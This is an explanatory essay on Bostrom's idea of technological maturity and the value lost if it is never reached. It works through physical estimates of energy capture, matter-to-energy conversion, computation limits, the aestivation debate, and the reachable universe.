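# The value of technological maturity: resource efficiency, space colonisation and the size of the loss if they are never reached

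## What is technological maturity, and why would missing it be a loss?

A civilisation is technologically mature when it can do nearly everything that physics and time allow. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that a permanent failure to reach this condition would be a loss comparable with human extinction, even though people would go on living. The case rests partly on physical estimates of how much matter and energy a civilisation could obtain and how much it could do with each unit. It also rests on ethics, because failing to use large resources is a large loss only if using them would be good and using more of them would be better.

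### The definition

Bostrom defines a technologically mature civilisation as one with capabilities that afford "a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum" that is feasible. He means what is feasible eventually, if no catastrophe cuts the effort short. Maturity is relative to that maximum, so a society a thousand times richer than ours would still be immature if the maximum were a million times our level.

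In a note, Bostrom added that a mature civilisation need not deploy its technologies, as long as it could develop and deploy them easily and quickly if it decided to. A civilisation of superintelligent machines (machines far better than people at almost every intellectual task) that could rapidly invent everything else would already qualify. By the same reasoning, so would a people who could settle other stars but preferred to stay at home. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) had made the related point that gaining a capability does not imply using it in a particular way, or at all. Maturity is therefore an opportunity that produces nothing of value on its own, and the argument about loss concerns what someone could do with it.

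Bostrom gives several examples of what a technologically mature civilisation could do. It could presumably settle space on a large scale with self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from materials they find on arrival, so a few launches could produce a great many probes. It could also redesign human biology, and build extremely powerful computers to run digital minds, either emulations of particular human brains or minds with no human original. Bostrom did not present the list as complete, and he expected some capabilities to be beyond present imagination.

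Bostrom (2024) still uses the term in *Deep Utopia*, where he asks what people would live for once their labour serves no practical purpose, and describes human nature at technological maturity as "entirely malleable". The book's definition, as quoted in a reader's review on Goodreads, mentions only control over nature and drops economic productivity. The difference does not affect the argument below.

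### Free energy, starlight and expected value

The scarce resource in this literature is free energy, the part of a system's energy that can still do useful work. A hot stone in a cold room can drive a small engine. Once the stone and the room reach the same temperature, the energy is all still there, but it can't drive an engine because entropy (roughly, how evenly the energy has spread out) has risen as far as it can. Bostrom also uses the term "negentropy", short for negative entropy, for what decreases as entropy rises. He argued that with mature technology, labour, land and machinery become mostly interchangeable and ultimately reduce to basic physical resources, and that the supply of free energy then puts a hard limit on production.

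Stars are now using up the universe's supply of usable energy. *Forecast for the Next Eon*, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, identifies nuclear fusion in stars as the main source of entropy at present. The light escapes into intergalactic space, where the expansion of the universe stretches and weakens it. A Dyson swarm, a large set of collectors orbiting a star, would capture most of the star's light before it escaped. It is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed the idea in 1960. The power could run computers that run digital minds. For such a mind, the length of life in years matters less than the resources available to it, because a slow computer running for a long time can give it as much experience as a fast one running briefly.

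Expected value is a way to weigh uncertain outcomes. It is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results, so a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives. A large enough outcome dominates the sum even if it is very unlikely. Much of the force of the case for technological maturity comes from this effect, which is also a reason to distrust the case.

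### Why stagnation counts as a catastrophe

Bostrom uses technological maturity to sort existential catastrophes. An existential catastrophe happens when intelligent life that began on Earth dies out prematurely, or when it loses most of its potential for desirable development and can never get it back. There are four classes:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
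- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that permanently secures only a small part of the possible value.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them for good.

"Humanity" here means Earth-originating intelligent life in general, so descendants who no longer counted as *Homo sapiens* would still belong to it.

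Defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone would be too narrow. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller population at subsistence level, with no advanced civilisation ever emerging again. Few would hesitate to call that a catastrophe. But permanent stagnation also counts in a much less obvious form that Bostrom calls plateauing, in which technology levels off somewhat above today's standard and healthy, peaceful, prosperous people live that way for as long as Earth can support them.

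He gives two reasons. Humanity's future could be so long that a persistent inefficiency adds up to an enormous total. A stagnant civilisation might also be unable to outlast Earth, which the brightening Sun will make uninhabitable perhaps a billion years from now. People in such a civilisation need not lose anything they had, but humanity would miss everything it could otherwise have done and the lives that would otherwise have begun, and it is a fair question whether that is a loss to anyone.

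The definitions do not establish that missing technological maturity would be a loss, so that claim needs an argument. An observer could tell that humanity had died out or stagnated without making a value judgement, and Bostrom says explicitly that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition. He calls the loss of maturity a "prima facie enormous loss", meaning that it appears enormous but further considerations could show otherwise.

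It also needs a workable idea of "potential". Greaves concludes that a loss of potential, properly understood, is a loss of expected value. If potential meant the best future still possible, almost nothing could destroy it. She imagines a worldwide dictatorship that is very likely permanent but has around a 1% chance of falling. The best future is still possible, yet the takeover surely belongs among the catastrophes. On the expected-value reading, humanity can suffer the catastrophe even if a very small chance of maturity remains.

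Bostrom's 2009 "Technological Completion Conjecture" holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He allowed that it might be false, for instance if some technology is consistent with physical law but too difficult ever to develop. If the conjecture is roughly right, permanent stagnation would be hard to bring about, because that effort would have to effectively cease and never resume.

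A single collapse would permanently prevent technological maturity only if something stopped the survivors' descendants from ever rebuilding, and he found it hard to think of a plausible case. An endless cycle of collapse and recovery would need a cause strong enough to bring down every civilisation, too weak to kill everyone, and unaffected by whatever each civilisation learned from the last. A plateau might come from a stable world regime that blocks new technology, perhaps with the help of ubiquitous surveillance, but the regime would have to last for an extremely long time. These are reasons to doubt that stagnation is likely, but they don't change how much would be lost if it happened. Extinction would prevent maturity just as completely.

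### From Parfit to Bostrom

Much of this thinking goes back to a 1984 passage by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would disagree. Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so killing the last 1% might prevent nearly all of civilised history.

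Parfit counted only time on Earth. By that measure, a humanity that reaches a plateau but survives the full billion years loses nothing. The argument that stagnation would be a disaster also needs two other claims, that each of those years could hold far more value than a year does now and that there are a great many resources beyond Earth to use.

Ćirković put a figure on this, first in a journal article of 2002 and then in the longer *Forecast*. He supposed that humanity would one day use the free energy of the entire Local Supercluster, the huge collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and asked what each century of delay would cost. The steps are simple enough:

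- He took the light that the supercluster's stars emit in a century as free energy lost for good.
- He converted that loss into the amount of information a civilisation could have processed, assuming that it could put a tenth of the energy to work.
- He divided by a rough figure for the information in one human being.

Ćirković estimated that about 5 × 10⁴⁶ lifetimes are lost for every century of delay, though he called any such estimate speculative. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, cited this work but objected that no known technology came anywhere near being able to use the lost entropy. He instead based his estimate on a count of stars and of computers whose designs already existed in outline.

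Ćirković and Bostrom also made different assumptions about value. Ćirković conjectured that civilisations want to maximise their total of "observer-moments", short stretches of some observer's experience, though he admitted that this was highly uncertain. Bostrom instead made assumptions about what is good. His conclusion follows if value is aggregative, meaning that one person's welfare counts no less because many others are also happy, and if later goods count as much as earlier ones. Bostrom's approach seems more useful to me because a critic can see exactly what to deny. Despite what his paper's title might suggest, he also concluded that a utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed, because never reaching technological maturity would be so much worse than reaching it late.

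Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) first defined existential risk and named four classes of it: "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". The idea of permanent stagnation developed from that of a crunch, in which human life continues in some form but humankind never develops into "posthumanity". By 2013 technological maturity had replaced posthumanity as the threshold. This was probably an improvement, because a limit on capability is, at least in principle, a matter of fact, whereas people may never agree on what humans should become.

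### The argument, step by step

The 2013 paper states the core of the argument in a few lines and gives its assumptions about value elsewhere. Put together, they run as follows:

1. Mature technology draws far more output from each unit of matter, energy, space and time than less advanced technology can.
2. Mature technology reaches far more of these resources, because it makes large-scale settlement of space possible.
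3. A civilisation can turn resources into things of value, such as very long and fulfilling lives.
4. This value adds up, so that two equally good lives count for twice as much as one. It does not depend on when a life takes place, or on whether the person already exists.
5. Therefore a civilisation that permanently loses the chance of maturity forfeits nearly all the value it could have attained.

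Bostrom presents the assumptions about value as a simple case that one could relax, and Bostrom in 2003 thought it enough for some significant part of the good to add up in this way. The quantities combine as a product:

attainable value = resources reached × output per unit of resource × value per unit of output

Resources might be measured in joules of free energy over a civilisation's whole lifetime, and output in computations or years of life. As an invented example, suppose a stagnant civilisation reaches a millionth of the resources that a mature one would and gets a thousandth of the output from each unit, and that each unit of output is worth the same in both. Multiplying these factors, the stagnant civilisation realises a billionth of the attainable value. Doubling the quality of every life in it would raise that to two billionths.

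The conclusion can therefore hold despite large errors in the numbers, but it is more vulnerable to errors in the structure of the formula. If other civilisations already hold most of the galaxies, the resources available to us may be a small fraction of what we would estimate from a map of the sky. If the trillionth happy life adds less value than the first, value per unit falls as output grows, and total value may level off long before the resources run out. The formula gives what a mature civilisation could attain, so the expected loss also depends on the probability that such a civilisation would survive and use its powers well.

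Each factor therefore needs its own test. Cosmology helps us estimate how much a civilisation could reach, and the physics of computation helps us estimate how much it could do with a joule, but we cannot measure what the output would be worth.

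## How much more could mature technology do with the same matter and energy?

Mature technology could get more out of a star by capturing more of its light, converting a larger share of matter into energy, and spending less energy on each computation. A single figure for how many minds a star could support combines these three gains, although they differ enormously in size and in how much new science they need. A further claim is that a joule will power much more computation in the distant future because the universe will be colder. This claim produces the largest numbers in this literature and is the most doubtful part of the case.

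### Capturing the Sun's output

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power, counting all fuels. The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly twenty trillion times as much. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of that light, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, so even covering the planet with perfect solar panels would raise our supply only about 9,000-fold. Capturing the Sun's full output, about two billion times what reaches Earth, would require collectors in space.

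This requires no new physical principle, because a solar panel works in orbit around the Sun much as it does on a roof. The obstacle is the amount of construction a Dyson swarm would take. In the product set out earlier, capture strictly counts as "resources reached", though a civilisation can achieve it without leaving its own star system.

A swarm that uses all of the Sun's light must get rid of the same amount of heat. A complete shell at Earth's distance from the Sun, radiating from its outer surface, would settle at about 390 K, or 120 °C. The temperature falls with the square root of the shell's radius, so a shell at room temperature would have to be about 1.7 times as wide, and one at 30 K about 170 times as wide. Lower temperatures matter for computing because colder machines can in principle use less energy.

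### Converting matter into energy

By Einstein's equation E = mc², a kilogram of matter is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Burning a kilogram of coal releases about 3 × 10⁷ joules, or three parts in ten billion of that energy. Living cells release about one part in ten billion when they break down sugar, according to Big Think. The Sun releases a far larger share by fusing hydrogen nuclei into helium, which has slightly less mass. *Fundamental Concepts* (Bambi and Nampalliwar, 2018) puts the share of mass that becomes energy in this process at about 0.7%.

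Matter falling towards a black hole can release much more than that. The gas usually orbits in a flat disc, where it heats up, radiates and gradually spirals inwards. At a certain distance, the innermost stable circular orbit, it can no longer hold a stable path, and it plunges into the hole without giving off much more light. What a civilisation could collect is the energy that the gas has lost by then. For a hole that does not spin, Bambi and Nampalliwar give this as

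share released = 1 − 2√2/3 ≈ 5.7%

Gas that orbits a spinning black hole in the direction of the spin can get closer before it plunges in, so it releases more of its mass as energy. At the greatest spin that general relativity allows, the share released is 1 − 1/√3, or about 42.3%. Real black holes cannot quite reach that spin, and *Astrophysical Black Holes* (2019) gives 20–30% as the practical range for fast-spinning ones.

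| Process | Share of mass that becomes energy |
| --- | --- |
| Burning coal | 0.00000003% |
| A star's light over its whole life | 0.07% |
| Fission of uranium-235 | just under 0.1% |
| Fusion of hydrogen into helium | 0.7% |
| Infall, black hole without spin | 5.7% |
| Infall, fast-spinning black hole | 20–30% |
| Infall, greatest possible spin | 42.3% |

The figure for a star's light comes from *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017). It is about a tenth of the figure for fusion because a star like the Sun fuses only around a tenth of its hydrogen before it dies. A civilisation that could feed the star's material into a fast-spinning black hole would therefore get roughly 300 to 450 times as much energy as one that only collected the starlight. Perfect conversion would yield about 1,500 times as much, which is the limit for this kind of gain. In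 *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman imagined reaching that limit with machines that turn ordinary matter into tiny black holes, which would evaporate into radiation almost at once, but nobody knows how to build such a machine.

Gas that falls into a black hole slowly and with little rotation doesn't radiate much, while gas that arrives too fast becomes so dense that it traps its own light and carries it into the hole. Steady brightness is also capped by the Eddington limit, at which the pressure of the outgoing light stops more gas from falling in. *A Dyson Sphere around a black hole* (2021) finds that the disc around a hole of five solar masses, shining at only 1% of this limit, would still give off about 1,600 times the Sun's output. If 10% of the gas's mass were converted to energy, one solar mass of gas would sustain that output for about 900 million years. *Type III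 Dyson Sphere of Highly Advanced Civilizations* (2011) describes mirrors around the giant black hole at the centre of a galaxy, where the available power might be more than 10⁸ times that of a single star.

The ability to convert matter into energy also changes how much is lost when starlight goes unused. Bostrom and Ćirković both treated the light now escaping from stars as an enormous loss. It is one for a civilisation that can never do better than collect starlight, because that light is most of its energy supply. But a civilisation that will one day convert 20% of matter's mass into energy loses only about a third of 1% of what it could eventually get from a star if the star shines unused for its entire life. Sandberg and colleagues also concluded that stars are not a major drain on resources if mature technology can turn mass into energy by other means.

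### The least energy a computation can use

There is a lower limit on the energy cost of erasing information, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer identified in 1961. Suppose a memory cell holds one bit, and it could equally well be a 0 or a 1. Erasing it means resetting the cell to 0 whatever it held before. Entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of states a system could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The cell starts with two possible states and ends with one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of something else has to rise by at least that much. If the surroundings take it up as heat at temperature T, the heat must be at least T times the entropy, which gives the Landauer limit:

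energy per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Present computers are far from this limit. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit arithmetic operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Newer chips do somewhat better. The H100's figure is more than 200 million times the limit for a single bit, but one multiplication changes thousands of bits inside the chip, so the gap per bit, and with it the room for improvement, is much smaller.

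Cooling a computer proportionally lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but a cold object radiates heat very slowly. Sandberg and colleagues worked out the trade-off for a civilisation with a fixed store of energy and a fixed surface to radiate from. Using the energy faster warms the computer, so each erasure takes more energy. The total number of erasures is proportional to the rate of energy use raised to the exponent −1/4, so using the store 10,000 times more slowly allows only ten times as many erasures.

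### Bradbury's estimate and the number of minds per star

The figure that Bostrom used in 2003 came from the futurist Robert Bradbury, who estimated that the output of one star could support 10⁴² operations a second, using computers built with advanced nanotechnology. His manuscript described "Matrioshka brains", nested shells of computers around a star in which each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Dividing the Sun's output by his figure gives the energy available for each operation:

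3.8 × 10²⁶ W ÷ 10⁴² operations/s ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ J

The estimate requires each operation to use about 1,800 times less energy than an H100 does. That energy is still about 130,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature if a useful operation erases one bit, but only about 130 times the limit if it erases a thousand. The improvement is large, but modest compared with the factor of twenty trillion from energy capture.

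Bostrom assumed that the human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second "or less". One star could then power 10²⁵ digital minds, each using about 38 watts. A living brain uses around 20 watts, so on these assumptions a digital mind would be no more energy-efficient than a brain.

His more conservative estimate allowed 10¹⁰ biological people per star, so the switch to digital minds appears to multiply the population by 10¹⁵. Most of that increase comes from capturing more of the star's energy, which doesn't require people to be digital. At today's average consumption of about 2,500 watts per person, 10¹⁰ people would use 2.5 × 10¹³ watts, and a swarm that captures the Sun's whole output would supply about 1.5 × 10¹³ times as much. The rest of the increase, a factor of about 65, comes from cutting the energy for each person from 2,500 watts to 38. The same starlight could in principle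 support about 1.5 × 10²³ biological people living in habitats around the star at today's rate of consumption.

The conclusion depends little on future improvements in computers. H100s would need about 70,000 watts to perform 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the Sun's output could power more than 5 × 10²¹ minds at that rate. Accounting for memory, communication and the supply of materials would reduce this number, but it would have to fall by a factor of more than 10¹¹ to reach ten billion people.

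### How much does a brain compute?

The weakest number in the estimate is probably the 10¹⁷. Joseph Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), compared several ways of arriving at one, including counts of the signals that pass between neurons and comparisons with artificial systems that do similar tasks. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at less than 10%. At Bradbury's efficiency, that range gives:

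| Operations a second per mind | Power per mind | Minds per star |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.4 W | 10²⁷ |
| 10¹⁷ | 38 W | 10²⁵ |
| 10²¹ | 380,000 W | 10²¹ |

Carlsmith estimated how much computation it takes to match the brain's performance. Emulating a particular person's brain closely enough to preserve that person could take more, depending on how much biological detail matters, so his lower estimates may not apply to emulations.

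One of his methods used the Landauer limit. A brain that runs on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, which suggests a ceiling on how much it computes, unless it uses some exotic way of avoiding erasures.

The last row of the table is also less worrying than it looks, because the brain runs on only 20 watts. If the brain does the equivalent of 10²¹ operations a second, it is nearly 20,000 times more efficient than Bradbury's computers would be. His computers would then be far from the best that physics allows, and a technologically mature civilisation would build something better. At worst, it could grow neural tissue and keep it alive. Even if keeping the tissue alive raised the energy needed tenfold, a star could still support about 2 × 10²⁴ brains, however many operations a brain performs.

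### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to steps that destroy information. An ordinary AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, destroys information because three different pairs of inputs produce an output of 0. A gate whose inputs can always be worked out from its outputs destroys no information, and thermodynamics sets no minimum on the energy it must dissipate. Computing with such gates is called reversible computing.

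Landauer's IBM colleague Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done reversibly. The machine keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs the procedure backwards until its working memory is clear again. Only preparing the input and recording the answer must dissipate energy. The method takes extra memory and steps, and commercial processors don't use it.

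A reversible computer still wastes some energy through something like friction. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, note that in the most physically realistic models the energy wasted by each gate operation is inversely proportional to the time allowed for it. If every processor runs ten times more slowly, each operation wastes a tenth as much energy and happens a tenth as often, so a processor draws a hundredth of the power. The same starlight can then run a hundred times as many processors, which together do ten times the work. But the civilisation needs matter to build the extra processors, and at some point it runs short of matter instead of energy.

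Errors limit the saving as well. Stray heat and quantum effects occasionally flip a bit, and correcting the mistake means erasing something. If errors occur at a steady rate, a slower gate has more time to go wrong. With τ for the time per operation and a and b for constants that depend on the hardware, the cost has the form

cost per operation = a/τ + bτ

This is lowest at τ = √(a/b), and going any slower wastes resources. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, add that a civilisation with finite matter has finite memory, so it must eventually erase old records to store new ones, unless it only rearranges the same data forever.

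Reversible computing might allow much more thought per joule than Bradbury's estimate, perhaps even more than one operation for every kT ln 2 of energy. How much more depends on the error rates and friction of machines that nobody has designed, so there is no good basis for a number.

### The limits of a colder universe

Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so erasing a bit requires less energy in colder surroundings. The coldest surroundings widely available in space are the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. It is now at 2.7 K and cools as the universe expands. If expansion keeps accelerating, as it does in the standard model, the temperature will fall exponentially.

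Dyson had hoped that life could use this cooling to go on forever, by living ever more slowly and hibernating for ever longer stretches. In his model, a creature at temperature T experiences time at a rate proportional to T but uses power in proportion to T². Suppose it is awake for a share of the time proportional to T, and T falls with time as t⁻ᵖ. Its total experience is then proportional to the integral of t⁻²ᵖ, and its total energy use to the integral of t⁻³ᵖ. If p is greater than 1/3 and no more than 1/2, its experience grows without limit while its energy use stays finite.

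Krauss and Starkman showed that this fails in a universe with accelerating expansion, because the temperature stops falling. Such a universe has a horizon, and nothing beyond it can ever reach us. The horizon produces very faint radiation at a constant temperature. Sandberg and colleagues put that temperature at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K and expect the microwave background to fall below it in about 1.4 trillion years. Each erasure therefore takes a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of erasures. Hibernation also needs an alarm clock to end it, and any alarm clock eventually fails.

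In their later paper, Krauss and Starkman calculated a limit for a civilisation that brings its energy home. Machines would travel outwards at nearly the speed of light, turn matter into radiation, and beam it back. Machines that go more than halfway to the horizon cannot get a signal home, and expansion weakens the beams from those that can. The civilisation could therefore collect only 1/64 of the energy within the horizon. That is about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules after a correction for the matter in the universe, enough to process at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits at the minimum temperature. This is close to the maximum number of operations the universe can have performed since it began, which Lloyd calculated as 10¹²⁰ in *Computational capacity of the universe*.

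Bostrom's 2013 paper gives a similar figure in a note. If a civilisation saved all the mass and energy in the accessible universe until the background stopped cooling, at around 10⁻²⁹ K, it could perform up to 10¹²¹ irreversible computations. The arithmetic is sound, since 10¹²¹ erasures at that temperature take about 10⁶⁹ joules, or the energy in 10⁵² kilograms of matter. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about twice that mass, but some 85% of the reachable mass is dark matter, which no known technology can use.

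It is worth comparing this with Bostrom's estimate from Bradbury's computers, which came to 10⁵⁴ years of subjective life. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, that is about 3 × 10⁷⁸ operations. (Bostrom's text gives 10⁷¹, apparently because it multiplies a number of years by a number of operations per second.) Getting from there to 10¹²¹ takes a further factor of about 3 × 10⁴², which breaks down roughly as follows:

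- A factor of nearly 10⁶ comes from using the energy in every kind of matter, where the Bradbury estimate uses only starlight over five billion years.
- A factor of about 10⁵ comes from reaching the Landauer limit at room temperature.
- A factor of 3 × 10³¹ comes from erasing bits at 10⁻²⁹ K instead of 300 K.

Nearly all of the increase therefore depends on temperature, and on machines that can work in surroundings 10²⁹ times colder than today's cosmic microwave background.

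### Does it pay to wait?

A joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits once the background reached its minimum temperature. Sandberg and colleagues therefore argued that a civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible should gather resources now and stay dormant until then. They called this aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation, and proposed it as a reason why we see no signs of aliens. They estimated that the mass of Earth alone, if saved for long enough, could power more computation than burning the entire observable universe today.

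Their more detailed estimates are much lower. Matter comes in lumps, and at around 10⁻⁸ K they expect quantum effects to replace heat as the main source of errors, so further cooling would help the hardware little. The background will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years. A joule will then be enough for about 3 × 10⁸ times as many erasures as it is now, still more than twenty orders of magnitude below the headline figure. They calculate that a civilisation using the ordinary matter of one supercluster could manage 10⁹³ erasures at this temperature, compared with 10¹¹⁵ close to the minimum temperature.

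Near the minimum, heat also becomes hard to dispose of. A civilisation the size of a supercluster would take around 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. Many physicists suspect that protons eventually decay, and Sandberg and colleagues take 10³⁴ years as the earliest this would happen. If protons decayed then, the civilisation would have time for fewer than 10¹⁷ erasures, about as many operations as Bostrom assigns to one brain in one second. The figure of 10¹²¹ seems best read as an upper bound set by energy alone, since it ignores how long the work would take.

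Bennett, Hanson and Riedel objected to the thermodynamics of the argument for waiting. In their view, it assumes that a computer can get rid of entropy only by pushing it into the microwave background. Landauer's limit would then depend on the background's temperature, and waiting for the background to cool would allow more computation. But today's universe is full of matter that is far from equilibrium, and such matter can absorb entropy as well as supply power. The resource a civilisation uses up is negentropy, and one bit of it erases one bit of error at any time, whatever the background's temperature.

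A simple case makes this clearer. Take two identical blocks with heat capacity C, one at temperature T₁ and the other at T₂. An ideal engine running between them can power a bit eraser, which moves entropy out of the computer's memory and into the cooler block. This can continue until both blocks reach the same temperature, (T₁ + T₂)/2. The number of bits erased is the total rise in the blocks' entropy divided by k ln 2:

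N = (C / k ln 2) × ln[(T₁ + T₂)² / 4T₁T₂]

The formula does not include the temperature of the microwave background, so waiting a trillion years would not change N, assuming the blocks could be kept from leaking heat for that long.

Waiting does help once everything within reach has come to a single temperature. The only difference left to exploit is then the one between that matter and the sky. For a block at temperature T_R and a background at T, Bennett and colleagues find that

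N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

When T is very small, N is roughly proportional to 1/T, as Sandberg and colleagues supposed. A civilisation that kept using the temperature difference as soon as it appeared would gain almost nothing after the first round, while one that waited would gain the full amount at the end. But this matters only once the civilisation controls all accessible matter and has used up every other temperature difference. Until then, it can compute without losing the later gain, as long as it puts its entropy into matter it controls. Hanson writes in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, an Overcoming Bias post summarising the reply, that a civilisation can use the negentropy it already has "without any penalty for early withdrawal".

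The physics supports the reply on the main point. The original argument assumed that all of a store of energy could do work and none of it could absorb entropy, which isn't true of ordinary matter. Sandberg confirmed to the three critics that they had summarised his argument fairly, so the disagreement does not seem to rest on a misreading. Large black holes are also at least one kind of very cold heat sink that already exists. The standard formula gives a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K for a black hole of a billion solar masses. Sandberg and colleagues mention in a note that such holes are far colder than the background, but they did not include this in their estimate of the gain from waiting.

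Part of the case for waiting still holds. The reply assumes ideal, perfectly reversible engines, and a commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that real engines always leak, so some entropy would escape into the warm background for good. A civilisation that radiates its waste heat into space, as an ordinary Dyson swarm would, loses whatever it could have gained by disposing of that heat later. Bennett and colleagues also concede that their model leaves out the thinning of the background radiation and the finite size of atoms, and that in a more realistic model the incentive to wait might not persist even at the end.

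Starlight escapes whether or not anyone uses it, so running computers on it now doesn't reduce the energy available later. The advice to wait also assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. Krauss and Starkman point out that if it grows stronger with time, the horizon's temperature will rise instead of staying fixed. Computing early would then be more efficient, by a factor of up to 10¹⁰ in one case they examined.

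Neither side of the dispute gives a civilisation a reason to delay gathering resources. Sandberg and colleagues expected it to expand first and sleep afterwards. Bennett and colleagues found an extra incentive to control as much matter as possible, because even cold, inert material could wall off some of the background radiation while that radiation is still relatively warm, preserving a temperature difference for later use.

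## How much of the universe could be settled?

The accelerating expansion of space has already put most of the galaxies we can see permanently out of reach. The region that anything leaving Earth now could ever reach, at up to the speed of light, is called the affectable universe, and it contains at least 10²¹ stars. Whether a civilisation could settle them depends mainly on engineering. A 2013 design for sending probes from a single star system to every reachable galaxy needs surprisingly little energy, but it relies on machines that nobody has built.

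### Why there is a limit

Gravity holds each group of galaxies together, but the distance between one group and another grows as space expands. Cosmologists therefore often use comoving distance, which is the actual distance divided by the scale factor a, the size of space relative to its size today. If a galaxy is 10 billion light-years away now, its comoving distance will still be 10 billion light-years when space has doubled and the actual distance is 20 billion. Measured this way, galaxies stay roughly where they are and light slows down. Once space has doubled, light needs two years to cover one comoving light-year. The furthest that a signal sent today can ever get is

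D = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future

In the standard cosmological model, the density of dark energy is constant, and cosmic distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they did so starting today, light leaving now would cover 8.7 billion comoving light-years in the first 12 billion years, then half the previous distance in each 12 billion years after that. The total would approach 17.3 billion light-years. Space is currently expanding somewhat faster than this, so the real limit is a little lower. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts it at 16.5 billion light-years.

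Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon. Ord knew of no name for the region inside it, so he proposed "affectable universe". The region includes some galaxies that are more than about 14.4 billion light-years away and are therefore receding from us faster than light. A probe can still catch some of these because the expanding space behind it carries it further from us.

We can see much further than we can travel. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light-years and the affectable part has a radius of 16.5 billion, so the affectable part is about 4.5% of the observable volume. Ord calculates that the affectable part holds 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because the count is uncertain, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Stars are only a small part of the matter there. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of it, and the gas may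 be as hard to use as the dark matter.

The boundary of the reachable region closes in by about one light-year a year, which is slow relative to the region's size. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, nothing leaving the Local Group (the 55 galaxies that gravity binds together with ours) will be able to reach any other group. Other groups will become isolated at around the same time. A fleet moving at a constant speed close to that of light would reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion, so stars would still be burning almost everywhere it arrived.

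Only about 2 billion of the reachable galaxies lie less than halfway to the horizon, near enough for settlers to send anything back to Earth. This limit would matter a great deal for a project that has to gather its results in one place, but much less if the value lies in the lives people lead in each galaxy, since those can go well without contact with Earth.

### Turning Mercury into a power station

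In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked whether humanity could begin settling the whole reachable universe from the solar system. They considered technology that does not exist, as long as it was consistent with known physics and they thought people could plausibly develop it. Their argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that people will eventually be able to do, under their own control, anything that already happens in nature. Living things copy themselves, so self-replicating machines should be possible. The second is that people can automate any task they can perform, so size alone does not make a task impossible.

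The plan starts with a Dyson swarm to supply the energy. Armstrong and Sandberg would build it out of Mercury, at roughly Mercury's distance from the Sun. A sphere at that distance has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. Spreading half of Mercury's mass over that area would give 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. That is more than enough, since the mirrors could be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a framework of struts.

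Taking a planet apart requires a great deal of energy, about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules for Mercury, or well over an hour of the Sun's entire output. Nobody could supply that at the start, so the project has to pay for itself as it grows:

1. Machines cover one square kilometre of Mercury with solar panels.
2. The collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power. A tenth of the power throws rock into space, and the rest goes into processing or is lost.
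3. Half of the rock is suitable for making new collectors, which takes five years.
4. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, and the mining speeds up.

Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre, and lifting a kilogram off the planet takes about 9 million joules. On these figures, the first square kilometre of panels can launch enough rock in five years to make more than 600 square kilometres of collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. Growth is exponential, so the total time isn't very sensitive to the details. Halving the efficiency would add only a few years.

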